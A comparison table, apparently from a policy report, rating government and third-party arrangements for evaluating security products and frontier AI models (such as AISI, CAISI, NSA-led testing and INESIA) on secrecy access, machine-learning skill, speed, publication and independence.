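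### The arrangements compared

The table leaves out the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which does research and doesn't evaluate companies' models. The entries for machine-learning skill are judgements based on public evidence, which is very limited for the NSA and INESIA.

| Arrangement | Access to secrets | Machine-learning skill | Speed | Publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
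| Orange Book programme | High | Not needed | About a year for C2 or B1 | Criteria, ratings and reports | Free of manufacturers, but inside the NSA |
| Common Criteria laboratories | Little needed | Not needed | Often too slow for the latest version | List of certified products | Manufacturer pays; NSA-managed body checks |
| Huawei centre | High, plus the company's source code | Not needed | 30 reports in 2020 | Detailed annual reports | Company pays; government-led board and auditors oversee |
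| AISI, with help from the NCSC and Dstl | Some, through partners and cleared staff | Strong | Days for automated tests, weeks for full ones | Many results | Civilian, but relies on companies for access |
| CAISI, with TRAINS | Through other agencies | Strong, but a small team | Varies | Mostly stopped in June 2026 | Civilian, but under White House pressure |
| NSA-led testing | Highest | Unknown | Up to 30 days of early access | Almost none | Also uses the models for its own missions |
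| INESIA | Probably good, through ANSSI and the security secretariat | Good in research, unproven on frontier models | Unknown | Unknown | No member collects intelligence, but one leader promotes industry |
| Federation of American Scientists' outside assessors | High | Unproven on frontier models | Would add a step to the NSA's review | Partner criteria public, benchmark classified | Free of developers, but sponsored by the Pentagon |
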